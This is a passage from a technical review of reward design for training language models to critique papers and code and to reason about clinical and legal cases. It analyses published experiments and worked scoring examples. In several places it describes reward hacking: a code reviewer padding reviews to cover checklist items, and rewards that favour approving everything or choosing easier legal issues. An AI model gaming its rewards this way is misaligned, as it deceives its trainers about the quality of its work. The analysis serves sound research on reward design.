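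- A sound but unimportant point loses 0.25.
- An unsound or repeated point loses 1.
- Stopping earns 1 if the review has covered the whole reference list. Otherwise it loses up to 0.5, depending on how much is missing.

This version reached an F1 of 37.1, compared with 45.1 for the single review-level reward. Its precision (42.3) and recall (42.8) were also lower. The two versions had been almost equal after supervised fine-tuning alone, so the gap arose during reinforcement learning. Ryu and colleagues conclude that a review-level F1 is "sufficient for dense reward modeling".

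PaperCritic therefore supports the SEVA principle in the sense that a grader should score each component. It doesn't show that each component needs its own credit, because the more successful version applied a single reward to the entire review.

But the experiment doesn't show that separate credit is harmful, because the two versions also differed in how they generated reviews and how heavily they penalized mistakes. One wrote the whole list in a single pass, while the other wrote each point as a separate output. To compare the penalties, suppose the next point will either match a new reference point, with probability m, or be unsound. Its expected point-wise reward is 2m − 1. If the review has covered a share c of the list, the penalty for stopping is 0.5(1 − c), so another point is worthwhile only if m exceeds (1 + c)/4. Halfway through the list, this threshold is 37.5%. By the earlier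 rule, a review with an F1 of 0.45 benefits from any point with a chance above about 23%. The point-wise reward thus discouraged some points that F1 would have encouraged, which could explain part of the lower recall, though not the lower precision.

A cleaner test would keep the single-pass review, apply each point's soundness and substance scores to that point's tokens, and apply the recall score to the whole review. The credit placement methods described earlier would allow this.

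### From papers to code, contracts and stories

Ryu and colleagues then tested PaperCritic, without further training, on four other kinds of review. The contract test used 100 contracts with 298 planted conflicts with the law, and the prompt included the relevant legal text. The story test used 100 deliberately damaged stories and checked only whether the feedback mentioned the biggest problem. Each pair of figures lists the original Qwen model's result first and PaperCritic's second.

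| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in Nature journals | 34.0 → 76.3 | 30.0 → 49.7 | 22.7 → 58.7 |
| Code review (SWE-PRBench) | 7.7 → 8.3 | 8.9 → 17.0 | 7.2 → 10.5 |
| Legal contracts | 13.7 → 14.7 | 15.0 → 37.3 | 13.8 → 20.1 |
| Stories | not measured | 78.0 → 90.0 | not measured |

Surprisingly, training on machine-learning papers improved code review. Supervised fine-tuning on the papers nearly eliminated the ability, lowering F1 on code to 1.5, but reinforcement learning then raised it above its original level. Performance is still very low. More than nine in ten of PaperCritic's code comments matched no human comment, although some of those may describe real faults the human reviewers missed.

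On code and contracts, recall roughly doubled while precision hardly changed. So the model learned to cover more potential problems, but its judgment of which ones are real didn't carry over. That is plausible, because the graders taught it which objections to a scientific claim are sound, which is of little use for judging database queries. Longer reviews may also have raised recall. On the ICLR test, PaperCritic's reviews were about one and a half times as long as the original model's, which gives a matching program more text in which to find matches.

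### A checklist reward for code

*Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained reviewers on code with generated faults, to avoid the gaps in human comments. A language model read the description of a real change, wrote its own version of the code, and compared it with the code that the developers had merged. It turned the differences into review comments and a checklist. During GRPO, the reward was the share of the checklist that a review covered, multiplied by a factor that shrank when the review was much longer than the reference. Of the 2,500 test cases, 250 had no fault, and the only correct response to those was "No comment".

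The seven-billion-parameter model scored 22.5 on the checklist measure before training, 24.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 25.7 after reinforcement learning with the checklist reward. It scored 25.1 when the reward was instead a language model's overall judgment of the review. This is the closest comparison in code review between component scoring and an overall judgment, but the difference is only 0.6 points in a single run, and the test uses the same kind of checklist as the reward. The paper's headline gain of 40% comes from a version of GPT-4o that had supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning.

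Removing the length factor barely changed the checklist score (25.4), but word overlap with the reference comments fell from 11.5 to 3.3 on a 100-point scale. Zhang and colleagues found that the model had learned to write extremely long reviews that touched on the checklist items. A coverage score doesn't reflect this problem because it measures only recall. The length factor only roughly compensates for the missing precision, since a short false alarm barely reduces the model's reward.

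### Rewards from what happens next

Another approach ignores the content of a comment and measures whether it leads to better code. Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, call their version CoRAL. They used 176,616 past reviews, each with the original code, one human comment and the revised code. Their model, based on CodeLlama-7B, writes one comment per change. They compared three rewards, training with Proximal Policy Optimization:

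- The similarity reward measures how close the comment's meaning is to the human comment.
- The loss reward gives a second model the comment and measures how well that model predicts the real revision.
- The fix reward has the second model revise the code and measures how closely the result matches the real revision.

The test measured word overlap between generated and human comments on a scale from 0 to 100. The median was 7.1 with supervised fine-tuning alone, 7.3 with the loss reward, 7.7 with the similarity reward and 8.7 with the fix reward. The fix reward thus produced comments closer to the human ones than the similarity reward did, even though it does not use the human comments. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the fix-reward model's comments over the fine-tuned model's in 70% of 1,000 pairs, and its choices matched a human judge's in 76 of 100 pairs.

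CoRAL shows that an outcome can be a good reward for a comment, but its output has only one comment, so it can't show whether a list of comments needs component scores. Its fix reward is also graded, not binary. A weakness of this reward is that the second model sees the code and may repair an obvious fault whatever the comment says. Every comment in a group would benefit equally, so GRPO's baseline would remove the average effect, but chance variation in the repairs would add noise.

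Passing tests is a firmer measure of feedback than resemblance to one past revision. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to write feedback that helps a second model, whose weights stayed fixed, correct its programs. The training raised the share of programs that passed their tests. Such a reward credits useful feedback without a reference list. But if a critique names one real fault and four imaginary ones, and the second model ignores the imaginary ones, the program still passes, even though a human programmer would have had to investigate all five.

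Other systems reward only the verdict. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a model that judges whether a coding agent's work is correct and receives +1 if its yes or no agrees with the tests and −1 otherwise. *Critique-Coder* (2025) also rewards only the final judgment of a critique. Mixing such training with ordinary coding problems raised the model's score on a coding benchmark by 2.4 points over training on coding problems alone. This is evidence that a binary reward on critiques can teach a model something about code, but the benchmark doesn't measure the quality of the critiques.

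A program can also check a single finding by running the reviewed code. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model reads a short program and either declares it correct or gives an input that should make it fail. The input earns a reward r if the program and a correct version give different results on it. Declaring the program correct always earns 0.3, even when it has a bug. The model gains by reporting a bug only if its chance of giving such an input exceeds 0.3/r, which is 30% for r = 1 and 60% for r = 0.5. If the reward for a real finding is too small, the model learns to approve everything. The check requires a correct version of the program and a fault that changes the result, so it would miss the unclosed log file.

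*CIVER* (2026) describes a way to check review findings without a list of known faults. The check scores a finding on the original code, on a version with a targeted repair and on versions with unrelated edits. A genuine finding's score should change only after the repair. The method distinguished defective code from repaired code in 77% of matched pairs, against 50% for guessing. That accuracy may be useful for filtering comments, but a model trained against such a grader would have many errors to exploit.

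The outcome closest to a review's purpose is whether a developer changes the code in response to a comment. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* uses this evidence to build its test, counting a human comment as a verified bug only if someone addressed it. This evidence is harder to use as a reward because developers can't respond to eight alternative reviews of every change. They may also accept a suggestion to rename a variable more readily than a warning that requires a redesign, so a model rewarded for accepted comments could learn to suggest easy changes.

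Outcome rewards can score individual findings in a review. A program can apply each proposed fix separately and run the tests on each one to identify which findings led to a working repair. For eight reviews with five findings each, this takes 40 test runs instead of the eight needed to test each review's fixes together. Findings about readability would still need a human or model grader.

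## Clinical reasoning

The parts of a clinical answer depend on one another more than the findings in a code review do. The model must identify the important findings, rank the possible causes (the differential diagnosis), choose tests that distinguish between them, recommend treatment and judge how urgent the case is. An early mistake can spoil the later parts. One dangerous recommendation can also outweigh everything else in the answer, which a reward that sums component scores handles badly.

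### A case of chest pain

Suppose a 62-year-old man arrives at a hospital with sudden, tearing chest pain that spreads to his back. His blood pressure is much higher in one arm than in the other. These findings suggest aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. A heart attack can cause similar pain, but the clot-dissolving drugs sometimes used to treat it can kill a patient with a dissection. A good answer mentions the difference in blood pressure between the arms, lists dissection as the leading diagnosis, recommends a CT scan of the aorta, recommends lowering the blood pressure without giving clot-dissolving drugs, and calls the case an emergency.

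A dangerous answer is correct except that it adds a clot-dissolving drug in case the patient is having a heart attack. An incomplete answer overlooks the difference between the arms and ranks heart attack above dissection. It orders the right scan and withholds the drug until the result arrives, but doesn't address the blood pressure. A vague answer says only that this is an emergency. The weighted sum below gives each part a weight of 0.2, and the safety gate sets the reward to 0 if the answer recommends something dangerous.

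| Answer | Findings | Diagnosis | Tests | Treatment | Urgency | Weighted sum | With safety gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Incomplete | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Vague | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If these three answers formed a GRPO group, the dangerous one would get an advantage of +1.07 under the weighted sum and −1.07 with the gate. The weighted-sum update would make every token of the dangerous answer more likely, including the name of the drug.

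Changing the weights can't fully solve this. If the other four parts keep equal weights, the dangerous answer scores below the incomplete one only when treatment has more than 43% of the total weight. No set of weights puts the dangerous answer below the vague one, because it scores at least as well on every part. Treatment scores zero whether the answer recommends nothing or something lethal, so the reward needs a penalty or a gate to represent harm.

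A gate also has a drawback, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every score is 0. If it recommends the drug in 90% of its answers to this prompt, that happens in 43% of groups of eight. Subtracting 1 from the score of each dangerous answer, instead of replacing the score with 0, would preserve the differences between those scores. But in a group where every answer is dangerous, the best one would get a positive advantage, and the update would reinforce its dangerous recommendation along with its good parts.

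False alarms add up, as they do under an all-or-nothing reward. If five independent safety checks each wrongly failed 5% of safe answers, about 23% of safe answers would get no reward. The gate also has to cover dangerous omissions, such as sending this patient home without a scan, or the model can pass it by recommending very little.

Gating the treatment score on the diagnosis would be a mistake here, though it suits cases where the diagnosis is settled. The incomplete answer ranks the wrong disease first, but its advice to withhold the drug until the scan is correct. Doctors often have to act before they know the cause, and a good treatment at that stage is safe under several diagnoses.

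### Hospital billing codes

The clearest comparison of rewards on clinical records concerns billing. In the United States, Medicare pays for a hospital stay according to its diagnosis-related group, one of more than 700 codes. The code depends on the principal diagnosis or procedure and on whether the patient had complications or other illnesses that made care more demanding. For example, one code covers heart failure without a major complication.

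*Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes DRG-Sapphire, a seven-billion-parameter model that reads a summary of a hospital stay and writes a code with an explanation. The researchers trained versions of it using GRPO with three different rewards:

| Result | Strict | Balanced | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the principal diagnosis right | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
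| Only the complication level right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Real code, both parts wrong | 0 | not listed | −0.5 |
| Not a real code | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The paper's list of dense rewards leaves out real codes with both parts wrong. The −0.5 for that case comes from the paper's rule for identifying hard cases. An output in the wrong format got −2 under all three rewards.

The strict reward gives credit only when both components are correct, with separate penalties for invalid codes and bad formatting. This makes it close to the control that the SEVA experiment lacked, one that would reward the correct label and valid format separately. The table shows the percentage of 26,244 test cases that each version got right, averaged over eight attempts.

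| Reward | Complete code | Principal diagnosis | Complication level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40.1 | 52.8 | 47.6 |
| Dense | 38.5 | 52.5 | 47.8 |
| Balanced | 38.1 | 52.1 | 48.2 |

Partial credit barely changed accuracy on either component, and the strict reward produced the most complete codes. When the model trained with the strict reward got the principal diagnosis right, it also got the complication level right 76% of the time (40.1/52.8), compared with 73% for the other two. This may be because, once the diagnosis is right, getting the complication level right adds 2 to the strict reward, 1 to the balanced reward and only 0.5 to the dense one. The researchers themselves suggest that denser rewards may lead the model to settle early for the easier parts.

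The strict reward leads by only 1.6 points, and each reward had one training run. With so many test cases, the choice of cases can't easily explain the gap, but other training changes moved accuracy by similar amounts. With the dense reward, for example, accuracy was 40.1% using DAPO's token averaging and 37.5% using Dr. GRPO's. The results therefore support the claim that partial credit was unnecessary here more strongly than the claim that it did harm.

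Uninformative groups don't seem to have held the strict reward back much. After training, the strict version produced no correct code in eight attempts for 51% of test cases. If training groups were similar, about half of them contained no success, though invalid codes could still have created differences within some groups. But replacing uninformative groups by sampling the same prompt again, up to 12 times, raised accuracy by at most 0.7 points and took much longer.

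Supervised fine-tuning mattered more than any of these choices. Without it, models trained with GRPO learned the required format but no correct codes. The three versions compared here started from a model fine-tuned on 2,362 cases. The final DRG-Sapphire, which used the strict reward and about 90 times as many fine-tuning cases, reached 54.8%.

Four physicians rated the final model's explanations in 30 cases and gave a median of 4 out of 5 for both helpfulness and accuracy. They didn't rate the versions trained with other rewards, so their ratings can't be used to tell which reward is best. The ratings do show that part of an output can be useful without a reward for its content, since GRPO rewarded only the code and the format. During training the model began stating the code before its reasoning, and forcing it to reason first lowered accuracy to 35.5%.

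A half-right billing code is of little use because the wrong complication level can lead to the wrong payment, so an all-or-nothing reward suits the task. Partly correct answers to medical questions are often more useful.

### Rubrics for medical questions

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics from reference answers and sorted the criteria into four categories. An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid) 0.9. In the version with separate scores, GPT-4o-mini marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is

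$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where w_j is the weight of criterion j and c_j is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise.

One question in the dataset is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 over the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast can harm the patient. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3.

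Suppose one answer correctly calculates 780, uses the patient's data and recommends the whole amount, which is an overdose. A lenient grader would give it 1.0 for the formula and 0.7 each for the calculation steps and the patient's data, for a reward of 2.4/5.3 = 0.45. Another answer safely recommends 150 and explains the danger of overcorrection, but shows no calculation. It would get 1.0 for the dose, 0.7 for the explanation and 0.9 for avoiding the pitfall, for a reward of 2.6/5.3 = 0.49. The safe answer's reward is only 0.04 higher, but a safety gate on the dose would widen the gap by reducing the first answer's reward to 0.

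The wording of the pitfall could even reverse this order. Gunjal and colleagues write that they phrase pitfalls positively, so a response earns points by avoiding them. But the pitfall in this example begins "Does not mention the risks". If the grader received that wording with a positive weight, the overdose answer would earn 0.9 for leaving out the risks. Its reward would rise to 0.62, and the safe answer's would fall to 0.32.

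### HealthBench as a training target

HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Gunjal and colleagues used it mainly as a test, but in one experiment they set aside 1,000 conversations for testing and trained on about 3,500 of the rest. One version of the model learned to imitate expert answers. The others were trained with GRPO, using a single rating from 1 to 10 as the reward, and differed in the information given to the grader.

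| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without a reference or rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a model's rubric, written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rating with the physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Rating with a model's rubric, written from a reference | 35.9% |

Showing the grader a reference answer without a rubric closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the worst and best ratings. A rubric written from such an answer added another 4.2 points. The paper claims that even its weakest rubric method significantly beats the reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points on 1,000 conversations.

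The test also favours the models trained with rubrics, because it scores responses against the same kind of criteria they were trained on. A model's score can rise while its answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with other medical rubrics. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, but Gunjal and colleagues report no clinicians' ratings of the trained models' answers.

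The weights made little difference. Training with all the criteria gave a score of 37.2%, and removing the pitfalls didn't change it. Removing the category labels raised the score to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfalls are hard for a model to write, and the confusing wording may be another reason they didn't help. A seemingly identical setup scored 35.9% in the table above, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

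### One rating with the rubric in view

In their main experiment, Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of using the same rubrics. One adds up separate marks using fixed weights, which they describe as potentially brittle. In the other, GPT-4o-mini reads the response with the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked best overall, and the model trained on it scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on ratings given without a rubric.

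This result is evidence against the claim that a grader has to score each component separately. The improvement came from telling the grader what to look for, and it could use that information without reporting separate marks. A rubric of four generic criteria, such as conciseness, produced separate marks but did worse than rubrics written for each question.

The single rating may have succeeded because it lets the grader judge how serious a mistake is in context. The weighted sum has to give the bicarbonate overdose 0.45, but a grader reading the same rubric could give it 2 out of 10. Gunjal and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Their comparison also doesn't show that a binary reward is enough, because the single rating has ten values and they didn't try a binary one.

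Rubrics helped some graders more than others. When Gunjal and colleagues trained models with different graders, adding the rubric to a single rating raised the score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter grader, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with a 14-billion-parameter one.

### Rubrics that draw on what happened next

Doctors treating a patient in hospital don't know how the case will turn out, but a hospital record shows what happened later. Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, used this information to write rubrics. Their method has four steps:

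1. The program cuts the record of a hospital stay into a past and a future at a random point.
2. A grader model reads both parts. It writes a question that a doctor could answer from the past alone, a reference answer that the future supports, and a rubric.
3. The model in training reads only the past and answers the question.
4. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and the resulting score becomes the main part of the GRPO reward.

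For example, a question could be whether to change an antibiotic dose because of the patient's kidney function, and the later record would show what the doctors did. This ties the rubric to real care, but their choice isn't necessarily the only good one. Nagar and colleagues also excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years. That makes the recorded care more likely to have been good, but it removes many of the cases in which a decision did harm.

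Each criterion has a weight between −10 and +10, with negative weights for unsafe or distracting content. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights and clipped to between 0 and 1. A serious mistake therefore lowers the reward but doesn't necessarily reduce it to zero. If the positive weights add up to 39, as they do in the method's fallback rubric, an answer that meets every positive criterion and makes one mistake with a weight of −10 still gets 29/39, or 0.74.

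The table shows scores for an eight-billion-parameter model on questions from 7,927 other hospital stays.

| Version | Accuracy | Completeness | Communication | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 66.6 | 58.7 | 91.6 | 75.3 |
| Imitating the reference answers | 42.1 | 17.8 | 86.0 | 52.4 |
| GRPO with the rubric reward | 69.2 | 67.9 | 90.2 | 78.0 |
| The same, merged with the original model | 80.8 | 81.0 | 90.5 | 84.9 |

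The paper's main result is that the merged model beats GPT-5, which scored 77.8. GRPO added only 2.7 points, mostly for completeness. Merging added about 7 points by keeping only about 15% of the changes training had made to the model's weights. However, the merged model's answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-5's, and the same grader supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. On HealthBench, which wasn't part of the training, the merged model scored 0.415, compared with 0.364 for the original model.

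Nagar and colleagues compared training on the rubric reward with imitation, but not with training on a binary reward, so their results can't show how much of GRPO's gain came from the detailed rubrics.

Two orthopaedic surgeons and two family doctors compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each one. The surgeons preferred the merged model's answer to GPT-5's in 85.6% of comparisons, but the family doctors preferred it in 48.0%. The surgeons valued exhaustive answers, while the family doctors wanted the conclusion first and fewer unnecessary tests. The right weight for completeness in the reward therefore depends on who will read the answer.

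The doctors also found dangerous errors that remained despite the scores. The model sometimes inferred a heart attack too readily and recommended clot-dissolving drugs, the same kind of mistake as in the chest-pain case. It also proposed new drugs without mentioning what the patient already took, which risks a harmful interaction. Nagar and colleagues suggest adding a criterion for drug interactions. A strict safety gate would also need a better grader, because the one they used agreed with the clinicians on only 76.7% of criteria.

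### A reward for matching words

Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026), in *MamaReason*, used simple rules instead of a grader model. They adapted a 31-billion-parameter model to maternal and child health, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning on 1,000 short cases. The reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{3}D + \tfrac{5}{18}F + \tfrac{1}{6}U + \tfrac{2}{9}M$$

where D is the score for the diagnosis, F for the critical findings, U for urgency and M for management (treatment, tests and referral).

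Most of these scores measure word matches. A diagnosis gets full marks if it shares at least half of its words with the reference. A finding counts as covered if any of its words longer than three letters appears anywhere in the output, so "severe bleeding" would count as covering "severe headache". The search includes the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, so a model can earn credit for a finding it never reports to the user. These rules take almost no compute, but like SEVA's formulas they give a lot of credit for content that may be wrong.

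The urgency score depends on how dangerous an error is. Labeling an emergency as routine scores −1, while overstating urgency by one level scores 0.3. When a case is either an emergency or urgent, the model scores higher on average by calling it an emergency if the probability of an emergency is above 41%. That caution is sensible, but 571 of the 1,000 training cases are emergencies and 397 are urgent, so a model that called every case an emergency would average 0.69.

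The −1 also has little effect on the total. An answer that labels an emergency as routine and gets everything else right has a reward of 1/3 + 5/18 − 1/6 + 2/9 = 0.67. An answer with a completely wrong diagnosis and everything else right gets the same reward. A patient whom the model wrongly labels as routine may not get help in time, so a gate would set the first reward to 0.

Adewuyi and colleagues tested the model on 217 pairs of similar cases with different diagnoses, counting a pair as correct only if the model got both right. Reinforcement learning raised the number of correct pairs from 132 to 138 when the model could reason before answering, and from 113 to 116 when it had to answer directly. These gains are small and come from a single training run. The test scored only the diagnosis, so it didn't measure whether the model became better at judging urgency or recommending treatment.

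Two clinicians rated 35 of the trained model's answers for clinical acceptability, averaging 3.6 and 4.1 out of 5. They could see the automatic verdicts, agreed with each other only slightly more than chance, and didn't review answers from the model before reinforcement learning. Adewuyi and colleagues report no run with a binary reward. A run with a reward of 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise would need only 4,000 training outputs, four per case, and would show whether the findings, urgency and management scores had contributed anything to the diagnoses.

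## Legal analysis

In a contract review, such as the one on which Ryu and colleagues tested PaperCritic, the findings are mostly independent. A legal memo is closer to a mathematical solution, because each part relies on the parts before it. Lawyers often write one in four steps, known in US law schools as IRAC:

- The issue is the legal question that the facts raise.
- The rule is the law that answers such questions, together with its authority, the statute or court decision it comes from.
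- The application explains how the rule fits the facts.
- The conclusion answers the question.

Suppose an English shop puts a £500 watch in its window and labels it £50 by mistake. A customer asks to buy it for £50, and the shop refuses. The issue is whether the two have made a contract. Under English law, a price in a shop window normally just invites customers to make an offer, which the shop may turn down. The shop refused the customer's offer, so there is no contract and it doesn't have to sell.

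### Right conclusions from unsound analysis

Now suppose a model writes a memo that misidentifies the issue. The memo assumes that a contract exists and asks whether the pricing mistake releases the shop from it. It correctly states that a contract is void if one side is mistaken about the price and the other side knows this. It argues that the customer must have known £50 was wrong, and concludes that the shop doesn't have to sell.

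The conclusion is right, but only because the mistake was obvious. If the label had shown £450, the customer would have had no reason to suspect a mistake, and the same reasoning would have led to the wrong conclusion that the shop had to sell.

A reward for the conclusion alone can't detect flawed analysis that reaches the right answer. For example, *ReGal* (2025), which trains models on Indian court cases, gives a binary reward for the predicted judgment. Many legal questions have only two possible answers, so flawed analysis often earns the reward by luck. Suppose 30% of a model's memos are sound, and these reach the right conclusion 90% of the time, while the rest reach it half the time. Then 62% of all memos get a reward of 1, and 56% of those are unsound (0.35/0.62).

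### Scoring a memo with the wrong issue

An alternative is to mark each of the four parts against a reference memo. The memo about the pricing mistake then gets 0 for the issue, the rule and the application, and 1 for the conclusion. The rule and the application get 0 only because they address the wrong issue.

A grader can instead score each part given the parts before it. The grader checks whether the rule is correct for the issue the memo chose, whether the application uses that rule properly, and whether the conclusion follows. The table compares this method with adding or multiplying the marks that the parts get when each is graded against the reference. All parts have equal weight. The lucky memo also picks the wrong issue, then misstates the law on mistakes, discusses irrelevant facts and reaches the right conclusion without explanation.

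| Memo | Sum | Product | Each part given the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound throughout | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wrong issue, careful afterwards | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Wrong issue, lucky conclusion | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

An outcome reward would give all three memos a score of 1. The sum and the product separate the sound memo from the other two, but neither distinguishes careful work on the wrong question from guesswork.

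Scoring each part given the earlier ones also makes it easier to diagnose a model's weaknesses. Suppose a model gets each part right 80% of the time if the earlier parts are right, and never otherwise. Scored against the reference, its issues are right 80% of the time, its rules 64% and its applications 51%. A developer might conclude that the model is worst at application, even though it is equally good at all three.

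German law requires something similar of human examiners. According to *SoK*, Nagl's (2026) survey of legal grading, an examiner may not penalize an error again in later steps that are wrong only because of it. The examiner decides how much weight to give the original error and its consequences.

That weight matters in training because full credit for later steps can reward the model for choosing an easier question. Suppose the model recognizes the true issue but would get only 60% of the later parts right if it addressed that issue. Its expected reward would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.70. If it would get 95% of the later parts right on an easier, irrelevant issue, its expected reward there would be 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.71. Halving the credit for everything after a wrong issue lowers the reward for the irrelevant issue to 0.36. The careful memo in the table would then get 0.375, still well above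 the lucky one.

Scoring is also difficult when one conclusion makes later steps unnecessary. A memo that concludes there is no contract for the watch has no damages to calculate. In an example from Nagl, one question carries four points, and a second, worth six, arises only if the answer to the first is yes. A candidate who defensibly answers no can earn only four of the ten points. Rescaling the total to four would give full marks for a much shorter analysis, and a model trained on that reward could learn to favour whichever answer ends the memo soonest. Nagl leaves the solution to the examiner and notes that nobody has yet tested an automatic legal grader on follow-on errors or alternative solutions.

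### One invented authority

Some errors make a legal memo unusable, however good the rest is. If a memo cites ten court decisions and one doesn't exist, 90% of its citations are real, but a lawyer who notices the invented case has to check the other nine, and a lawyer who misses it may rely on it in court. If each citation has an independent 2% chance of being invented, about 18% of memos with ten citations contain at least one invented case.

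The reward needs a gate against invented authorities, just as it needs one against dangerous medical advice. A program can check whether a cited decision exists, but a lawyer or a good grader model has to judge whether it supports the memo's argument. The reward also has to require authority for each rule, or the model can pass the gate by citing nothing.

Detailed criteria don't guarantee that a grader will notice fatal errors. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a language model graded three machine-written judgments using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. The model gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the examination committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

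### Scale's tax-law experiment

Scale, the AI company whose researchers developed Rubrics as Rewards, describes an experiment on tax cases in an undated article on its website. A model received the background of a case and wrote an analysis with an issue, a rule, an application and a conclusion about who won. In one case, a company that counts shops' inventory argued that West Virginia should exempt its services from sales tax as electronic data processing.

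The model was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on 51 cases, each with a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. For the inventory case, these included naming the winner, applying the right section of the tax code and explaining that the real purpose of the service was counting, not data processing. A grader model marked the criteria but based the reward on an overall judgment of the analysis, not on the sum of the marks.

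On 41 test cases, the trained model scored 79.49%, compared with 71.79% for the same model without training and 76.92% for GPT-4.1. These percentages match 31, 28 and 30 cases out of 39, but don't match whole numbers of cases out of 41. If 39 is the true number, the trained model got three more cases right than before training and one more than GPT-4.1. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

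The experiment also can't show that the rubric was necessary, because Scale reports no run in which the reward depended only on naming the winner. Scale wrote the account itself, and it promotes a service the company sells. None of the other legal training studies discussed here replicates the experiment.

### Component and outcome rewards in court cases

In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a binary reward. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict prison terms in Chinese criminal cases. The model looks up statutes, earlier cases and local guidelines, lists the factors that affect the sentence, and then predicts the term.

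One of their examples shows how an error in the rule leads to errors in later steps. A man defrauded someone of 50,000 yuan, which counts as a "huge" amount under Hunan province's guidelines and carries a sentence of three to ten years. He had confessed and compensated the victim, so the court sentenced him to three years. A rival system missed the local threshold and recommended one to two years.

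The outcome reward was 1 if the predicted term fell in the correct one of ten ranges and 0 otherwise. The full reward weighted this outcome reward at 80% and a grader's rating of the listed factors at 20%. The table shows accuracy on 1,698 test cases.

| Training step | Outcome reward only | Outcome and factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| 40 | 33.0% | 35.9% |
| 80 | 34.5% | 35.6% |
| 140 | 36.2% | 38.4% |

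The factor score helped, but the binary reward alone produced about three-quarters of the improvement by step 140. The final gap between the two versions is 37 cases, and each was run only once. GRPO learned from the binary reward even though the output has several parts, contrary to Yuan and colleagues' claim that a coarse reward leaves it with nothing to learn from. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the quality of the factors under the two rewards, so the results don't show whether the factors were worse under the binary reward.

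In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a larger advantage for component scores. They graded legal answers on their elements (the people involved, facts, statutes and decision) and on their chain of reasoning (its order, completeness, correctness and lack of repetition). They then used the scores to pair better answers with worse ones, and trained a separate reward model on these pairs for each dimension. They did this partly because rubric scores often tied, a problem usually associated with binary rewards.

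They then trained Qwen3-8B separately for each dimension, using either the reward model or an outcome reward based on the final answer. The elements test averages results on five tasks with known answers, such as identifying the charge or the length of the sentence. The reasoning test covers seven aspects of a judgment, three of which appear below.

| Training | Elements | Reasoning | Dispute | Statutes | Judgment |
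|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 60.6 | 56.0 | 39.0 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| With outcome reward | 60.9 | 55.3 | 36.5 | 37.9 | 37.6 |
| With reward model | 66.7 | 56.4 | 37.3 | 39.6 | 38.5 |

In the reasoning test, the outcome reward improved the judgment but made the model worse at identifying the dispute and the statutes. This fits the idea that an outcome reward mainly improves what it checks. But the elements test also measures final answers, and the outcome reward barely helped there, so something else may have limited it.

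Cai and colleagues attribute the gains to scoring several dimensions. But the element scores came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much stronger model than the one they trained, so the reward model also passed on some of DeepSeek's legal judgment. To separate the two explanations, they would have to train another reward model on DeepSeek's overall verdicts without the element scores.

### Rewarding parts that fit together

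Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, built the dependence between parts into the reward. Their models read the facts of a Chinese criminal case, choose the articles of law that apply, name the charge and predict the sentence. A consistency reward averages three scores:

- The score for facts and articles measures how often cases with similar facts involve the chosen articles.
- The score for articles and charge gives each article 2 points if it directly governs the charge, 1 if it is related and 0 if it is not, then divides the total by the maximum. With one governing article and one unrelated article, the score is 2/4 = 0.5.
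- The score for charge and sentence is highest for the most typical sentence for that charge.

These scores take little computation, but a model can score well by making the same mistake throughout its answer. If it treats a theft as fraud, cites the fraud article and predicts a typical fraud sentence, only the score for facts and articles can reveal the error. The sentence score also favours typical punishments in unusual cases.

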